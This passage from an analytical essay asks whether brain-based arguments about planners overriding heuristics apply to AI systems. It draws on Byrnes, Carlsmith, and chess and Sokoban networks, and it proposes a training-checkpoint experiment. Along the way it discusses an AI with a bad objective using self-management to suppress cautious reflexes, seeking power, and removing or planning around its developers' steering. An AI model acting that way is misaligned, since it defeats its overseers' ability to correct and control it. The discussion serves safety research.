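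This is a serious argument, but both halves are doubtful for AI, the one about novelty more so than the one about stakes. The effect of stakes on people seems to depend on planning taking effort, and a network has no effort to save in a single pass. A reasoning model might learn to think longer about questions that look important, but only if training rewarded it for doing so. If novelty automatically gave a planner control, Leela's look-ahead should have more influence in the unfamiliar positions, but it is overridden there. A heuristic can be broad enough to apply strongly to situations that never came up in training, and one that favours caution might suppress a dangerous plan as easily as a winning sacrifice.

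The argument from indirect control is stronger because it doesn't require the planner to win any particular conflict with the heuristics. A planner can choose the situation in which the heuristics will act, or train them in advance. Byrnes notes that a hunger striker's desire for freedom will "punch above its weight" because it has more foresight behind it. If the striker makes a commitment that is hard to break, it will almost certainly serve that desire, since hunger doesn't lead to long-term plans. Byrnes attributes the difference to social instincts, because such schemes involve thinking about oneself, which brings to mind how one looks to others and feelings such as pride.

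An AI might not have those instincts, but the advantage of foresight doesn't depend on them. An agent with written reasoning could notice that it tends to get distracted by keys, write itself a note to ignore them, and read the note before each move. The reflex would be just as strong but would affect its moves less. Developers often want this kind of self-management because it makes agents more reliable, but it would help a planner with a bad objective just as much.

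Carlsmith also sees a general pressure towards explicit planning. People want AIs that can do many different things and cope with new obstacles, and reasoning from goals to means suits this better than brittle rules. He warns that a system with a messy mixture of planning and heuristics can still seek power, and gives humans as an example.

Weakness of will might at least provide a warning. A reader of Byrnes's 2020 post suggested that a system steered by rewards has a reason to remove the steering quickly, and might make a clumsy attempt before it was able to succeed. Byrnes agreed that such an early attempt would be welcome but had little confidence that it would happen, because the system might take a long time to understand how its developers steer it, and by then it might be competent enough to plan around them.

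### Why brains might tell us little

Both conclusions rely on features of the brain that an AI may lack. According to Asterisk's essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, he expects that large language models won't scale to general intelligence and that researchers will arrive at a design more like the brain, with a learning system and a simpler system that steers it. The essay acknowledges that if large language models do scale, his model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. The most capable AI systems are currently built around language models, so they don't have the design that a close comparison with the brain would require.

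The premises themselves give a more general reason to draw no inference from brains to AI. Whether reflexes or flexible strategies come first depends on the task and on what the network has already learned. The balance between them depends on which conflicts appeared in training, the planner's goal depends on what training could distinguish, and the penalty on thinking depends on the developer. Because these all vary, measuring them in rats can't establish what they would be in an AI system. Even neural networks that play board games differ from one another: the plan determines the Sokoban agent's moves but is often overridden in Leela. A rat is unlikely to be a better guide to a network than another network is.

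Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from internal states. Their argument applies less to whether a process controls an action, because researchers can test that without deciding what the system's goals are.

The case against inference is persuasive about forecasts, but Alexander's argument also yields a prediction that researchers could test on networks. If the policy shifts towards the planner with training, a chess network should discard fewer of the solutions its look-ahead finds as training continues. Sandmann and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, not one network at different stages of training. Researchers could save copies of a network throughout its training, identify the leading move in the middle layers of each copy, and count how often the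 final output replaces a correct one. A steady fall would support the fourth premise, at least for chess. If the count levelled off while the network kept getting stronger, weakness of will would look more like a lasting result of training on average loss than a stage that AIs pass through.
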